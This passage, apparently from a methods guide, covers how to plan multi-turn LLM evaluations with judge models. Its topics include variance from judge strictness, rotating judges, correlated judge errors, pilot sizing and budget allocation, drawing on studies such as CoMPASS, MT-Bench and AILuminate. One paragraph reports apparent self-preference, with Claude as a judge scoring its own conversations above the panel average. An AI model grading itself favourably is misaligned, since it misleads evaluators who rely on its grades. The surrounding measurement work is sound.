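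This is a worst case, since the researchers chose the most influential votes, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. It shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that the other 57,475 votes were useless. In a contest between only two models with that many votes, a lead of two standard errors would take about 480 removals to erase. The comparison is rough, because an upset against a weak model has unusual influence in a Bradley–Terry ranking, but two is still far fewer than 480.

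MT-Bench may be more robust partly because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions, as Huang and colleagues suggest. But it also compares only six models, and they found that rankings are more robust when the gaps between models are wider. When models are close, they recommend asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that separate the models better, and improving the quality of the votes. A leaderboard can also let models share a rank when the votes can't separate them.

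## How many judge models are needed, and how should they be assigned?

Many multi-turn evaluations use one judge model to grade every conversation. If that judge is stricter or more lenient than others, the error affects every score. Adding judges reduces this error, but adding conversations does not. The number of judges needed depends on how they differ and on whether the evaluator wants to make a claim about those particular judges or about judges in general.

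### What repetition, scenarios and judges each reduce

A judge model may grade the same reply differently on different runs. It may also be stricter or more lenient overall than other judges, or rank the same replies differently, for instance by placing warm replies above cautious ones when another judge does the reverse.

Judges can differ in how they rank individual replies or whole target models. Disagreements about individual replies mostly average out over many scenarios, but a judge's preference for one target model's style does not.

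| Source of error | Component | Repeated grading reduces it | More scenarios reduce it | More judges reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge changes its own grade | σ²(e) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A judge is generally strict or lenient | σ²(j) | No | No | Yes |
| Judges order particular replies differently | σ²(sj) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judges rank target models differently | σ²(mj) | No | No | Yes |

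### Disagreement within and between judges

Two studies from June 2026 compared how often a judge disagrees with itself to how often it disagrees with other judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. These reversals were concentrated in a few questions. The median rate per question was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but each judge had a rate above 20 percent on eight questions.

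These rates are probably higher than an evaluator would usually see, because the study chose responses of similar quality. It also shuffled their order between runs, which may have caused some of the reversals.

A majority vote over 11 runs had a 95 percent chance, on average, of matching the majority over all 50. Repeating runs this way makes each judge's verdict stable, but the two judges' 50-run majorities still differed on 7 of the 29 questions.

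Setting the temperature to zero lowered the reversal rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for one judge and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for the other. This makes verdicts more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open-weight models judged whether summaries were consistent with their sources. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries.

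| Judge | One run with sampling, on average | One run without sampling | Majority of three sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

Turning off sampling makes a judge give the same answer each time, which hides its uncertainty without averaging it out. The same three judges were less consistent when they chose between pairs of two-turn MT-Bench conversations. Krippendorff's alpha across three runs was .27, .51 and .56, and the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases. Repeated grading is therefore worth considering when a judge makes a forced choice.

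Graded scores can vary much more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score the same outputs ten times on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation for one output averaged .043 to .054 across the ten runs, depending on the metric, and .100 to .221 across three judges from different companies.

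The paper describes the variance between judges as two to four times the variance within a judge, but these figures are ratios of standard deviations. The ratio of variances is roughly 4 to 16, after subtracting the rerun noise that the between-judge figures also contain.

Most of this disagreement was about how to rank the answers rather than how strictly to score them. Krippendorff's alpha, which drops if one judge is stricter than another, ranged from .42 to .68. Rank correlations, which ignore strictness, were almost the same, at .43 to .68. When Dalerci and colleagues read the disputed cases, they found that GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted inferences from the text.

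### Why strictness dominates an average

When an evaluator averages many grades, a judge's strictness can become the largest source of error. Messing collected four target models' replies to 36 AILuminate prompts and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 items. Three judges graded every item, with five wordings of their instructions and eight repetitions. The table shows what contributed to the variance of the mean score.

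| Source | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| Judges differ in strictness | 43.8% |
| Items in the same hazard category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| The effect of a wording depends on the judge | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three terms that involve judges added up to 73 percent. With any one judge left out, the total was between 68 and 83 percent, so no single judge was responsible. About 94 percent of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

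These shares apply after averaging and are quite different for a single grade. Averaging divides the strictness component by 3, the number of judges, but divides the component for disagreement about particular items by 141 × 3. For a single grade, the disagreement about items is therefore about 54 times as large as the difference in strictness (16.7 × 141/43.8). This fits the result from Dalerci and colleagues, who looked at single outputs. Strictness is the main concern when estimating the average failure rate, but disagreement about particular items matters most when each reply needs a correct label.

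Based on the same shares, an unlimited number of items would remove the 20.8 and 16.7 percent terms and lower the standard error by about a fifth. Going from three judges to six would halve the three terms that involve judges, which would also lower the standard error by about a fifth.

Messing treats the judges as fixed in the statistical model but still counts the differences between them as error, to allow for judges outside the panel. If a claim concerns only the average of these three judges, the 43.8 percent no longer counts as error. The 16.7 percent still does, because a new set of items would produce new disagreements.

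Evaluators can also use the components to decide what to fix. Messing recommends recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others', and reviewing the individual items on which judges disagree. Before removing a judge, though, an evaluator should check its grades against human labels, because that judge may be more accurate than the others.

### Why more data can make an interval worse

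In Messing's Chatbot Arena experiment, the target was the average result over three judges and five wordings. The ordinary 95 percent interval's coverage fell to 78 percent at 2,000 matches because the interval came from one judge with one wording.

Each combination of judge and wording has its own long-run average, which differs slightly from the average of all 15 combinations, and adding matches does not remove that difference. If s² is the variance between matches, τ² is the variance between combinations, and n is the number of matches, the interval extends 1.96 × s/√n on each side, while the typical error is √(s²/n + τ²).

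A standard deviation (τ) of only 1.4 percentage points among the combinations' averages is enough to produce the published 78 percent coverage at 2,000 matches. This assumes that each match counts as a win or no win, with the measured average of .389, and that the combinations' averages are normally distributed. The table shows what the same assumptions imply for other sample sizes.

| Matches | Interval extends on each side by | Chance that it contains the target |
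|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 points | 94% |
| 500 | 4.3 points | 90% |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 78% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 49% |

As matches are added, the reported uncertainty shrinks faster than the real uncertainty, though the estimate itself doesn't get worse. When Messing added the variance between judges and wordings, coverage stayed at or above 95 percent. It was somewhat too high in large samples because the wider interval also allows for new judges and wordings.

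Developers can also exploit error that more data can't remove. Before Llama 4 launched, researchers found 27 private variants of it on Chatbot Arena. If a developer submitted 27 equally good variants of a model and published only the best score, Messing projects an expected gain of 41 Elo points (the leaderboard's rating unit) with 3,464 votes per model and one judge using one wording. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the gain to 7 points, compared with 10 for human voters.

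### Three ways to assign judges

Having every judge grade every conversation multiplies the number of judge calls. *CyclicJudge* proposes that judges take turns instead. Its model for the scores of one target model, in the notation used here, is

X = μ + s + c + j + e

where s is the scenario, c the conversation, j the judge's strictness and e everything else, including all interactions with the judge. Suppose there are n scenarios with m conversations each, and K judges from a pool of P grade every conversation. The variance of the mean is

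σ²(s)/n + σ²(c)/(nm) + σ²(e)/(nmK) + [σ²(j)/K] × (P − K)/(P − 1)

The last factor corrects for the limited pool of judges. It equals 1 for a single judge and 0 when the evaluator uses the whole pool, because the model measures each judge's strictness relative to the pool's average.

The table compares three ways to use a fixed number of judge calls, B, per scenario. The scenario term, σ²(s)/n, also remains under all three.

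| Assignment | Conversations per scenario | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge grades every conversation | B/P | [Pσ²(c) + σ²(e)]/(nB) |
| A randomly chosen judge grades each conversation | B | [σ²(c) + σ²(j) + σ²(e)]/(nB) |
| Judges take turns | B | [σ²(c) + σ²(e)]/(nB) |

Having the judges take turns is never worse than the other two assignments. Each judge grades the same number of conversations, so differences in strictness cancel, and no two judges grade the same conversation. If each scenario has one conversation, the judges take turns across scenarios. The evaluator should shuffle the scenarios first, or one judge might get all the mathematics questions.

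*CyclicJudge* tested this on MT-Bench and MindEval, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both target models and judges. All five judges graded every conversation, so the study could simulate each way of assigning judges by drawing subsets of the grades. The simulated variances closely matched those calculated from the formulas.

For Llama on MT-Bench, the variance components are .882 for scenarios, .238 for conversations, .503 for judges and 1.130 for the residual. With 80 scenarios and five judge calls per scenario, the variance excluding the scenario term is .0058 if every judge grades every conversation, .0047 if judges are assigned at random and .0034 if they take turns. The scenario term adds .0110 to each, giving standard errors of .130, .125 and .120. Taking turns is therefore only slightly more precise than the full panel for an absolute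 score. It also requires five conversations per scenario instead of one, and the comparison leaves out the cost of running them.

### A fixed panel or judges in general

The choice between one judge and several matters far more. Suppose Llama has one conversation on each of the 80 MT-Bench scenarios. If one judge from the panel grades them all, the error variance is

(.882 + .238 + 1.130)/80 + .503 = .531

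which gives a standard error of .73 on the ten-point scale. Strictness accounts for about 95 percent of the variance. If all five judges grade every conversation, and the claim is about this panel's average, the judge term disappears:

(.882 + .238 + 1.130/5)/80 = .0168

If only these five judges matter, the standard error is .13, the square root of the .0168 error variance. If they are a sample of all possible judges, differences between judges add to the error. The published variance of .503 is the average squared deviation over the five judges, so estimating the variance among all judges means dividing by 4 instead of 5, which gives .629. Averaging over five judges reduces this to .126, and adding .0168 gives .143, for a standard error of .38.

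| Who grades the 80 conversations | Judge calls | Standard error for this panel | Standard error for judges in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80 | .73 | .81 |
| A random judge for each | 80 | .19 | .40 |
| Five judges in turn | 80 | .17 | .39 |
| All five judges | 400 | .13 | .38 |

For a claim about judges in general, the last design uses five times as many judge calls as the one above it but is barely more precise. Only more judges would help. A standard error of .25 would require 19 judges taking turns on the same 80 conversations.

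That number is very uncertain because it comes from five judges that were not a random sample. If strictness is normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 2.3 points. It is usually more practical to name the panel and its model versions, and to limit claims about absolute scores to that panel. If a company withdraws one of the judges, the evaluator needs to regrade some old conversations with the replacement.

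With one judge, Llama's average on MindEval has a standard error of .53 on a six-point scale. Differences in strictness between judges account for an even larger share of the variance here, 99 percent. With five judges taking turns, the standard error of the panel's average is .05.

A judge's strictness also varies between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so an evaluator can't measure a judge's strictness on one benchmark and use it to correct scores on another.

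Using several judges also improved rankings. On MT-Bench, a single judge chosen at random put a different model first than the full panel did in about half of the simulations, no matter how many conversations it graded. With 50 calls per scenario, the top model differed from the panel's in 6.7 percent of simulations when judges were assigned at random, 2.5 percent when every judge graded every conversation and 0.2 percent when judges took turns. These differences mattered little, however, because the top three models had close averages of 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61.

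On MindEval, all three multi-judge assignments always put the panel's top model first. Any of four judges would also do so alone, since each reproduced the panel's entire ranking when given all the data; only Qwen, the weakest judge, did not. One capable judge can therefore be enough for a ranking, but the evaluator needs a crossed pilot to know which judges agree.

### What taking turns cannot remove

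Rotating the judges gives the same expected score as using the full panel, so any bias in the panel's average remains. The MT-Bench scores show how much that average can depend on which models are on the panel.

| Judge | GPT-5.2's score | Llama's score | Qwen's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7.91 | 7.87 | 8.02 |
| Llama | 8.81 | 8.71 | 8.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 6.90 | 6.10 |
| Average of all five judges | 8.72 | 7.87 | 7.13 |

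GPT-5.2 leads Llama by .04 points when Qwen is the judge, by .10 when Llama is, and by 1.77 when GPT-5.2 is. Analysis of variance on the nine single-judge scores gives variance components of .06 for target models, .32 for judge strictness and .53 for the interaction between model and judge. With a single judge, Eρ² would be only about .10. This case is extreme because each judge grades itself and two competitors, but it shows that a comparison on the same material can still depend heavily on the judge.

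Some of the interaction looks like self-preference. On MindEval, Claude's score for itself was .412 above the panel's average for Claude, while its scores for the other four models were all below the panel's averages. Without its own grade, Claude's average would fall from 4.43 to 4.33, still the highest. These data can't rule out that Claude graded itself accurately. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant self-preference in their three judges, although each judge graded only 40 of its own outputs per metric.

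It is cleaner to use judges that are neither targets nor close relatives of targets. Dropping each model's grades of itself is only a partial solution, because every target would then have a different panel and differences in judges' strictness would no longer cancel.

The number of judges needed for a ranking depends on σ²(mj). In Anand's MT-Bench study, one judge with unlimited questions could distinguish two systems only if they differed by about .47 points. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges, so four judges would lower it to .24 and eight to .17, the median improvement reported in published papers. But with the benchmark's 80 questions, even unlimited judges would leave a threshold of about .17, because the systems' relative performance varies between questions. Detecting a small improvement can therefore require more questions as well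 as more judges.

These calculations assume that each new judge makes its own mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges on 1,133 pairs of responses with known answers and found an average correlation of .206 between their errors. The formula for the effective number of turns applies here too:

10 / (1 + 9 × .206) = 3.5

Ten judges were therefore equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. Differences in model family, prompt style or training did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was .391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

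An error that all judges share doesn't appear in any variance component, since it raises or lowers every grade together. Finding it requires comparing the judges' grades with known answers or human grades.

### Two judges with the same ranking and different findings

In CoMPASS, the overall scores from the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, had a rank correlation of .80 across all conversations. When computed separately for each target model, the correlation averaged only .47 and ranged from .17 to .82.

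| Target model | Spread of Claude's scores (standard deviation) | Correlation between judges | Average gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .14 | .28 | .56 |
| GPT-5 nano | .18 | .17 | .76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .34 | .63 | .75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .43 | .82 | .74 |

The judges' scores were closer for Claude Haiku than for Gemini 3 Flash, but Haiku's conversations were so similar that small disagreements changed their order. The pooled .80 is high largely because the eight target models behave very differently. It supports the ranking of the models, on which the two judges correlate at .98, but is much weaker evidence of whether pressure changes one model's behaviour.

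The 24 planned comparisons between pressure and control addressed that second question, and 10 of them had different results depending on the judge. The increase was significant in 22 comparisons with Claude's grades and in 12 with GPT-5.2's. In 7 of the 10 where the results differed, the estimated effects were in opposite directions.

This happened because the judges graded differently at the bottom of the scale. If one judge had added the same amount to every grade, that amount would have cancelled in the comparison with the control. Suppose Claude gives an ordinary control reply a 0 and GPT-5.2 gives it a 1. If the target model then mildly plays along under pressure and both judges give that reply a 1, Claude's grade rises and GPT-5.2's stays the same. If the target model instead sets an explicit boundary and both judges give that reply a 0, Claude's grade stays the same and GPT-5.2's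 falls. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, both Claude target models had negative effects for all three kinds of pressure.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model that can describe such differences. In this model, the chance that a judge gives a reply with underlying quality θ a grade of at least k is

1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − βₖ)])

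Here α is how sharply the judge's grades respond to quality, and βₖ is the point where a grade of k or higher becomes more likely than not. For CoMPASS, θ would be how strongly a reply reinforces attachment, and the threshold between 0 and 1 would be much lower for GPT-5.2 than for Claude. Fitting the model can put two judges on a comparable scale, but it can't recover a distinction that a judge didn't make, for example if GPT-5.2 gives a 1 to both a neutral reply and one that sets a clear boundary.

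A pilot may not reveal that judges' grades correlate weakly. Singh and colleagues planned to exclude any behaviour with a correlation below .5, and they applied that rule to pilot data. In the full data, two of the three behaviours in the dependency score would have failed, with correlations of .49 and .48.

Evaluators should therefore check agreement again on the final data, within each target model, and rerun every planned comparison with each judge separately. If the judges disagree about a comparison, a sample of human grades from the low end of the scale can show which judge applies the rubric as intended.

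## How should a fixed budget be divided?

With variance components from a pilot, an evaluator can calculate the error of a design before paying for it. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the claim, including which users and what length of conversation it covers.
2. List the facets, and decide which are random and which are fixed for this claim.
3. Run a small pilot that crosses the facets.
4. Estimate the variance components, with an interval for each.
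5. Use the error formula to project the error of several candidate designs.
6. Choose the cheapest design that meets the target, and check that it would still do so if the least certain components were larger than estimated.
7. Report the design along with the score.

The target in step 6 can be a generalizability coefficient or a standard error. Stanford AIMS Lab uses a coefficient of .90 as an example, which requires the relative error variance to be no more than a ninth of the variance between target models. A coefficient of .80 allows a quarter. A coefficient suits a ranking. For a pass mark or a comparison of two versions, a standard error in points works better, because the coefficient also depends on how much the tested models differ.

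### How large does the pilot have to be?

The best evidence on pilots comes from Messing's study of political ideology, in which judge models either rated answers from 1 to 5 or chose between two answers. The pilot used 30 items, three wordings, three temperatures, three judges and five repetitions, or 4,050 calls for each scoring method, and cost $16 in total. The full study increased these to 150 items, five wordings and eight repetitions, or 54,000 calls per method, and cost $75. The table shows the percentage of variance from each source.

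| Source | Ratings, pilot | Ratings, full study | Choices, pilot | Choices, full study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items within a category | 75.1 | 72.4 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 11.3 | 12.8 | 28.7 | 29.7 |
| Repetitions and everything else | 8.5 | 9.1 | 36.6 | 31.4 |
| Judges differ overall | 2.5 | 1.7 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| The effect of a wording depends on the item | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

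The pilot identified the largest source of error for both methods. Messing tested the projections by using a pilot-sized subset of the full data to predict the error variance of the full design. The prediction was within 5.8 percent for choices but 25.5 percent too low for ratings, so a team relying on the ratings prediction would have needed about a third more data than planned. This was a fairly easy test, since the subset came from the same data it was used to predict. Messing advises treating such projections as accurate to within 20 to 30 percent.

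A pilot of 180 calls (30 items, two wordings and three repetitions) costs less than a dollar and can show which source of variance is largest. In simulations, the projections were right about the most useful design change 98 percent of the time. They were little better than chance when adding wordings and adding repetitions were almost equally useful, but in that case choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

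Pilot results don't transfer well between target models. In another simulation, projections for a noisier model were off by 55 to 59 percent when they used components from a low-noise model, and by 127 to 154 percent when the models were swapped. The recommended first change was wrong only 9 to 13 percent of the time. An evaluator can therefore use another model's components to decide what to add, but not how many. The two scoring methods in the table also have very different profiles, so a pilot with ratings is a poor basis for planning a pairwise benchmark.

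None of these pilots included conversations. A multi-turn pilot also needs at least two conversations for each combination of scenario, simulated user and target model. With only one, a model's particular weakness on a scenario can't be distinguished from an unlucky run, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains for benchmark items. The judges also need to grade individual turns, or the conversation and turn variance components can't be separated.

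The number of levels of each facet matters more than the total number of calls. If the levels' true effects are normally distributed and the pilot measures each one precisely, the 95 percent interval for their variance is a fixed multiple of the estimate:

| Levels in the pilot | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 × estimate | 1,018 × estimate |
| 3 | 0.3 × | 39 × |
| 4 | 0.3 × | 14 × |
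| 10 | 0.5 × | 3.3 × |
| 30 | 0.6 × | 1.8 × |

Using two judges can show that judges differ, as it did in CoMPASS, but gives almost no information about how much a third would differ. Judges are usually the cheapest to add, because they can regrade the pilot's transcripts. A reasonable pilot might cross two target models, 15 scenarios and three simulated users, with two conversations per combination, and have five judges grade all 180 conversations. With only three simulated users, the estimate of the variance between them would still be very uncertain, so the evaluator should plan for a value well above it.

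Confidence intervals are also less reliable when a facet has few levels. Messing found that with about three levels, 95 percent intervals that treat the estimated variance components as exact cover the true value only 80 to 90 percent of the time. A parametric bootstrap corrects this by simulating many datasets from the fitted model and re-estimating the components in each.

Pilots can also reveal faults that averaging would not fix. In Messing's pairwise pilot, judges chose the second answer about 81 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 92 percent of the time. After Messing balanced the order of the answers and added a correction for position, the rate in the full study was 66 percent.

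Software makes the estimation easy, but the evaluator has to specify what the scores are meant to distinguish. *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to the R package aiEvalR, treats the task as the object of measurement and the model as a source of error. A high coefficient then means that the scores separate easy tasks from hard ones. To rank target models, the evaluator has to swap the two roles.

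### Projections from CoMPASS

The variance shares that Singh and colleagues published for the overall CoMPASS score are enough for a small D study. Set the total random variance of one turn's score to 1, which makes the components .0308 for personas, .1798 for conversations and .7894 for the residual. For one target model under one pressure condition, the error variance of the mean is

.0308/(personas) + .1798/(conversations) + .7894/(turns)

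where each divisor is the total number in the design. The original plan had four personas, five conversations with each and 12 turns per conversation:

.0308/4 + .1798/20 + .7894/240 = .0077 + .0090 + .0033 = .0200

The table compares this with other designs.

| Personas | Conversations with each | Turns in each | Total turns | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 240 | .0200 | .141 |
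| 4 | 5 | 24 | 480 | .0183 | .135 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 480 | .0138 | .118 |
| 20 | 1 | 12 | 240 | .0138 | .118 |
| 20 | 1 | 6 | 120 | .0171 | .131 |
| 40 | 1 | 6 | 240 | .0086 | .092 |

Doubling the length of every conversation lowers the standard error by only 4 percent. Giving each of the 20 conversations its own persona, instead of using four personas across them, lowers it by 17 percent with no extra turns. Doubling the number of conversations with the original four personas would lower it by the same amount. Even with half the turns, 20 personas give a more precise mean than the original design.

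Suppose the target is a standard error of .12. The CoMPASS script applies its strongest pressure in turns 9 to 12, so six-turn conversations would miss it, although 24 personas with one such conversation each would meet the target with only 144 turns. Among 12-turn designs, 20 personas with one conversation each meets the target with the fewest turns, 240. Writing 16 more personas takes work, but the evaluator does it once and can use them with every target model and condition.

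These projections rest on four assumptions. The first concerns the persona component, which was estimated from only four personas, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .01 to .43. Using 20 personas instead of four would lower the error variance from .0148 to .0128 at the low end of that range and from .119 to .034 at the high end. More personas help in both cases, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

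The statistical model also has no term for the interaction between persona and target model, so the interaction's variance is mostly included in the conversation component. If it made up a third of that component, the error variance of the original design would be .0320 instead of .0200, because repeated conversations with the same four personas would not average it out. The design with 20 personas would stay at .0138, because every conversation has a new persona and it doesn't matter which component the variance belongs to.

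A third assumption is that turns are interchangeable, but the script makes later turns more demanding. Some of the residual is therefore a planned trend rather than noise, and a six-turn mean would estimate a different quantity from a 12-turn mean. This makes the comparison between six and 12 turns the least trustworthy part of the table.

All the components come from one judge. Scores between 0 and 3 can't have a standard deviation above 1.5, so the original design's standard error is at most .141 × 1.5, or .21 of a point. The two CoMPASS judges' averages over all turns differed by .66 (.600 and 1.259). For a claim about the absolute level of attachment, adding judges or checking the existing ones against human grades would matter much more than choosing among the designs in the table.

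### The best number of turns for the money

Extra turns are worth buying when starting a new conversation is expensive. Suppose it costs c₁ to start a conversation and c₂ to run and grade each turn. A conversation with n turns then costs c₁ + c₂n, and a budget B pays for B/(c₁ + c₂n) of them. Leaving aside facets that don't depend on the number of conversations, the error variance of the mean is

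[σ²(c) + σ²(t)/n] × (c₁ + c₂n)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two don't involve n, one grows with n and one shrinks:

σ²(c)c₁ + σ²(t)c₂ + σ²(c)c₂n + σ²(t)c₁/n

The sum is smallest where the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which gives

n = √[(c₁/c₂) × (σ²(t)/σ²(c))]

The budget has dropped out. A team with more money should hold more conversations of the same length, not longer ones.

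In CoMPASS, σ²(t)/σ²(c) is .7894/.1798, or about 4.4. The table shows the best conversation length for several start-up costs, and how much more 12-turn conversations would cost for the same precision.

| Start-up cost, in turns | Best number of turns | Extra cost of using 12 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 7 | 9% |
| 33 | 12 | None |

Start-up costs are low when two language models talk from a stored persona, and higher when each conversation needs a newly written scenario or a person who must first read instructions. If each conversation has a new persona, c₁ includes the cost of writing it and σ²(c) includes the persona variance.

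Turn 12 usually costs more than turn 1, but the formula gives every turn the same cost. Language models generally keep no memory between calls, so the evaluator resends the whole transcript each time. Over 12 turns, the target model processes the equivalent of 78 turns of text (1 + 2 + ⋯ + 12), and over 24 turns it processes 300. The simulated user also processes the growing transcript, as does a judge that grades each turn in context. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the difference.

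If resending one earlier turn costs a tenth as much as running a new one, turn k costs c₂ × [1 + .1(k − 1)], where c₂ is the cost of a turn with nothing resent. If starting a conversation costs as much as ten such turns, the best length is five turns, down from seven when resending is free. For the same precision, 12-turn conversations then cost 30 percent more than conversations of the best length, compared with 9 percent more when resending is free.

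This calculation doesn't apply when the evaluator wants to measure late turns. For a claim about turns 9 to 12, every conversation has to run through the first eight turns, which effectively become part of the start-up cost. The script then sets the length, and the evaluator chooses only the number of conversations.

An evaluator can still save money by grading fewer turns, which matters when people do the grading. Suppose 20 personas each have one 12-turn conversation, but the judge grades only four random turns from each. Using the CoMPASS variance components, the error variance is .0308/20 + .1798/20 + .7894/80, or .0204. This is almost the same as in the original design, but it requires grading only 80 turns instead of 240. Random selection keeps all stages of the conversation in the sample but could miss an isolated failure, so it suits a mean score but not a worst-turn score.

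### How much has reallocation saved?

For the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing projected the error of 360 designs and plotted it against the number of calls each requires. In the usual design, one judge grades each of the 141 items once with a single wording, which takes 141 calls. Using three wordings and three judges takes nine times as many calls and cuts the standard error by 49 percent. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions takes 120 times as many calls as the usual design but lowers the error by only a few percent more. Beyond about 1,000 calls, adding more reduced the error little.

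Some of the improvement required no extra calls. With the total fixed at 141, designs with fewer items and more judges had a standard error up to 9 percent lower.

The ninefold cost applies only to grading replies that already exist, and all 50,760 calls in the AILuminate experiment cost about $12. In a multi-turn evaluation, holding the conversation often costs more than grading it. If it costs ten times as much as grading the conversation once, grading it nine times raises the total cost from 11 units to 19, or by a factor of 1.7. The saving would also be different, because grading the same conversations again can't reduce the variance between them.

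On MMLU, the best plan was to use all 200 exam questions before adding wordings. Messing also simulated asking each question three times with one wording, which used two-thirds of the calls on repeats that achieved little. At larger budgets, the best plan had roughly half the error of any single-wording plan with the same number of calls.

These savings are in precision, which doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. Messing checked accuracy on 50 model responses about political institutions, where nine people had judged which country each response favoured. Across 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature, agreement with the human majority ranged from 66 to 84 percent and averaged 77.7 percent. Averaging over judges and temperatures, as the D study recommended, gave 80 percent agreement, higher than 73 percent of the single combinations achieved. The gain over a typical combination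 is modest, but without human labels an evaluator couldn't know whether the combination they had picked was a good one.

### Different designs for different claims

How an evaluator should divide a fixed budget among turns, raters and prompts depends on whether the goal is to rank models, test one model against a safety limit or find out whether a new version behaves differently from the previous one.

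| Design choice | Ranking models | Testing a safety limit | Detecting a change between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that matters | Relative | Absolute | Error of the difference |
| Scenarios | Many, the same for every model | Many, sampled to represent actual use | The same set for both versions |
| Conversations per scenario | Usually one | Usually one | Several, if the set is fixed |
| Simulated users | One may do, after a crossed check | Several, or one checked against real users | The same one, with its version frozen |
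| Judges | Several, unrelated to the targets | Several, checked against human grades | The same ones, grading both versions together |
| Figure to plan with | Eρ², or the standard error of a difference | Distance from the limit in standard errors | Smallest change worth detecting |

When the goal is to rank models, anything that affects all of them equally cancels out, so the budget should go to whichever facet changes their order most. This is often the scenarios, but it can be the judges. Dividing the ratings among several judges costs about as much as having one judge do them all.

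Testing a model against a safety limit is more demanding because no errors cancel. Suppose a model may fail in at most 5 percent of conversations and its true rate is 3 percent. An 80 percent chance of showing that it is under the limit, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, requires a standard error of about 0.80 percentage points. If the only error came from sampling independent conversations, about 450 would be enough.

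Now suppose that differences in judges' strictness move the measured failure rate by a standard deviation of one point. With one judge, no number of conversations is enough, because the error from the judge alone exceeds the allowed error. Three judges would need about 930 conversations in total, and five would need about 650. Because the judges can divide the conversations between them, going from three judges to five saves about 280 conversations at almost no extra cost.

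The required sample size also depends on how close the model is to the limit. aiEvalR illustrates this with a pass mark of 5. A prompt whose repeated scores are 9, 9 and 10 passes every time, while one with scores of 4, 6 and 5 passes on some runs and fails on others. A safety evaluator can therefore start with a small sample. If a model gets through 59 independent conversations without a failure, the evaluator can rule out a failure rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent one-sided confidence. Models that fail once or twice need a larger sample. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance, since testing repeatedly until a model passes would let too many unsafe models through.

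When comparing two versions of a model, the evaluator often cares only about a fixed set of scenarios. The interaction between version and scenario is then part of the change and no longer counts as error, so a repeated conversation is as useful as one on a new scenario. With the CoMPASS components and 12-turn conversations, the error variance of the difference is

2 × (.1798 + .7894/12)/N

for N conversations with each version. An 80 percent chance of detecting a change of .2, where 1 is the standard deviation of a single turn's score, requires 97 conversations with each version. CoMPASS held 100 with each target model across its five conditions, so it is about the right size for this purpose. Detecting a change of .1 would take 386.

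Comparing new conversations with last year's published scores would halve the cost, but any difference could come from changes in the judge or the simulated user as well as the target model. Regrading the old transcripts with the current judge removes the differences due to the judge. Removing those due to the simulated user requires using the old simulated user for the new conversations, or running new conversations with the old target model if it is still available.

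### What to report

Readers can't redo a D study unless they know the design. Messing reviewed 13 widely used benchmarks and annotation studies, and only four fully reported any uncertainty. All four reported uncertainty from sampling items or votes, but not from the choice of wording or judge, or from any interaction.

Messing's checklist for a basic report includes the exact text of every prompt; each model's name, version, provider and date of use; the temperature; the number of repetitions; and the rule for extracting scores. A fuller report adds a description of how the researchers produced the alternative wordings. If the scoring criterion is subjective, or a later statistical analysis will use the scores in place of true labels, the report should also give the variance components, the projected error and the reasons for the chosen numbers.

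A report of a multi-turn evaluation also needs to give the simulated user's model and instructions, the number of scenarios and the families they belong to, the number of conversations per scenario, and how much of the transcript the judge saw. It should give the actual number of turns as well as the planned number, because conversations can end early. In CoMPASS, the conversations averaged 9.4 turns instead of 12, which raises the projected error variance from .0200 to .0209. The report should also say which facets were treated as random in calculating the standard error.

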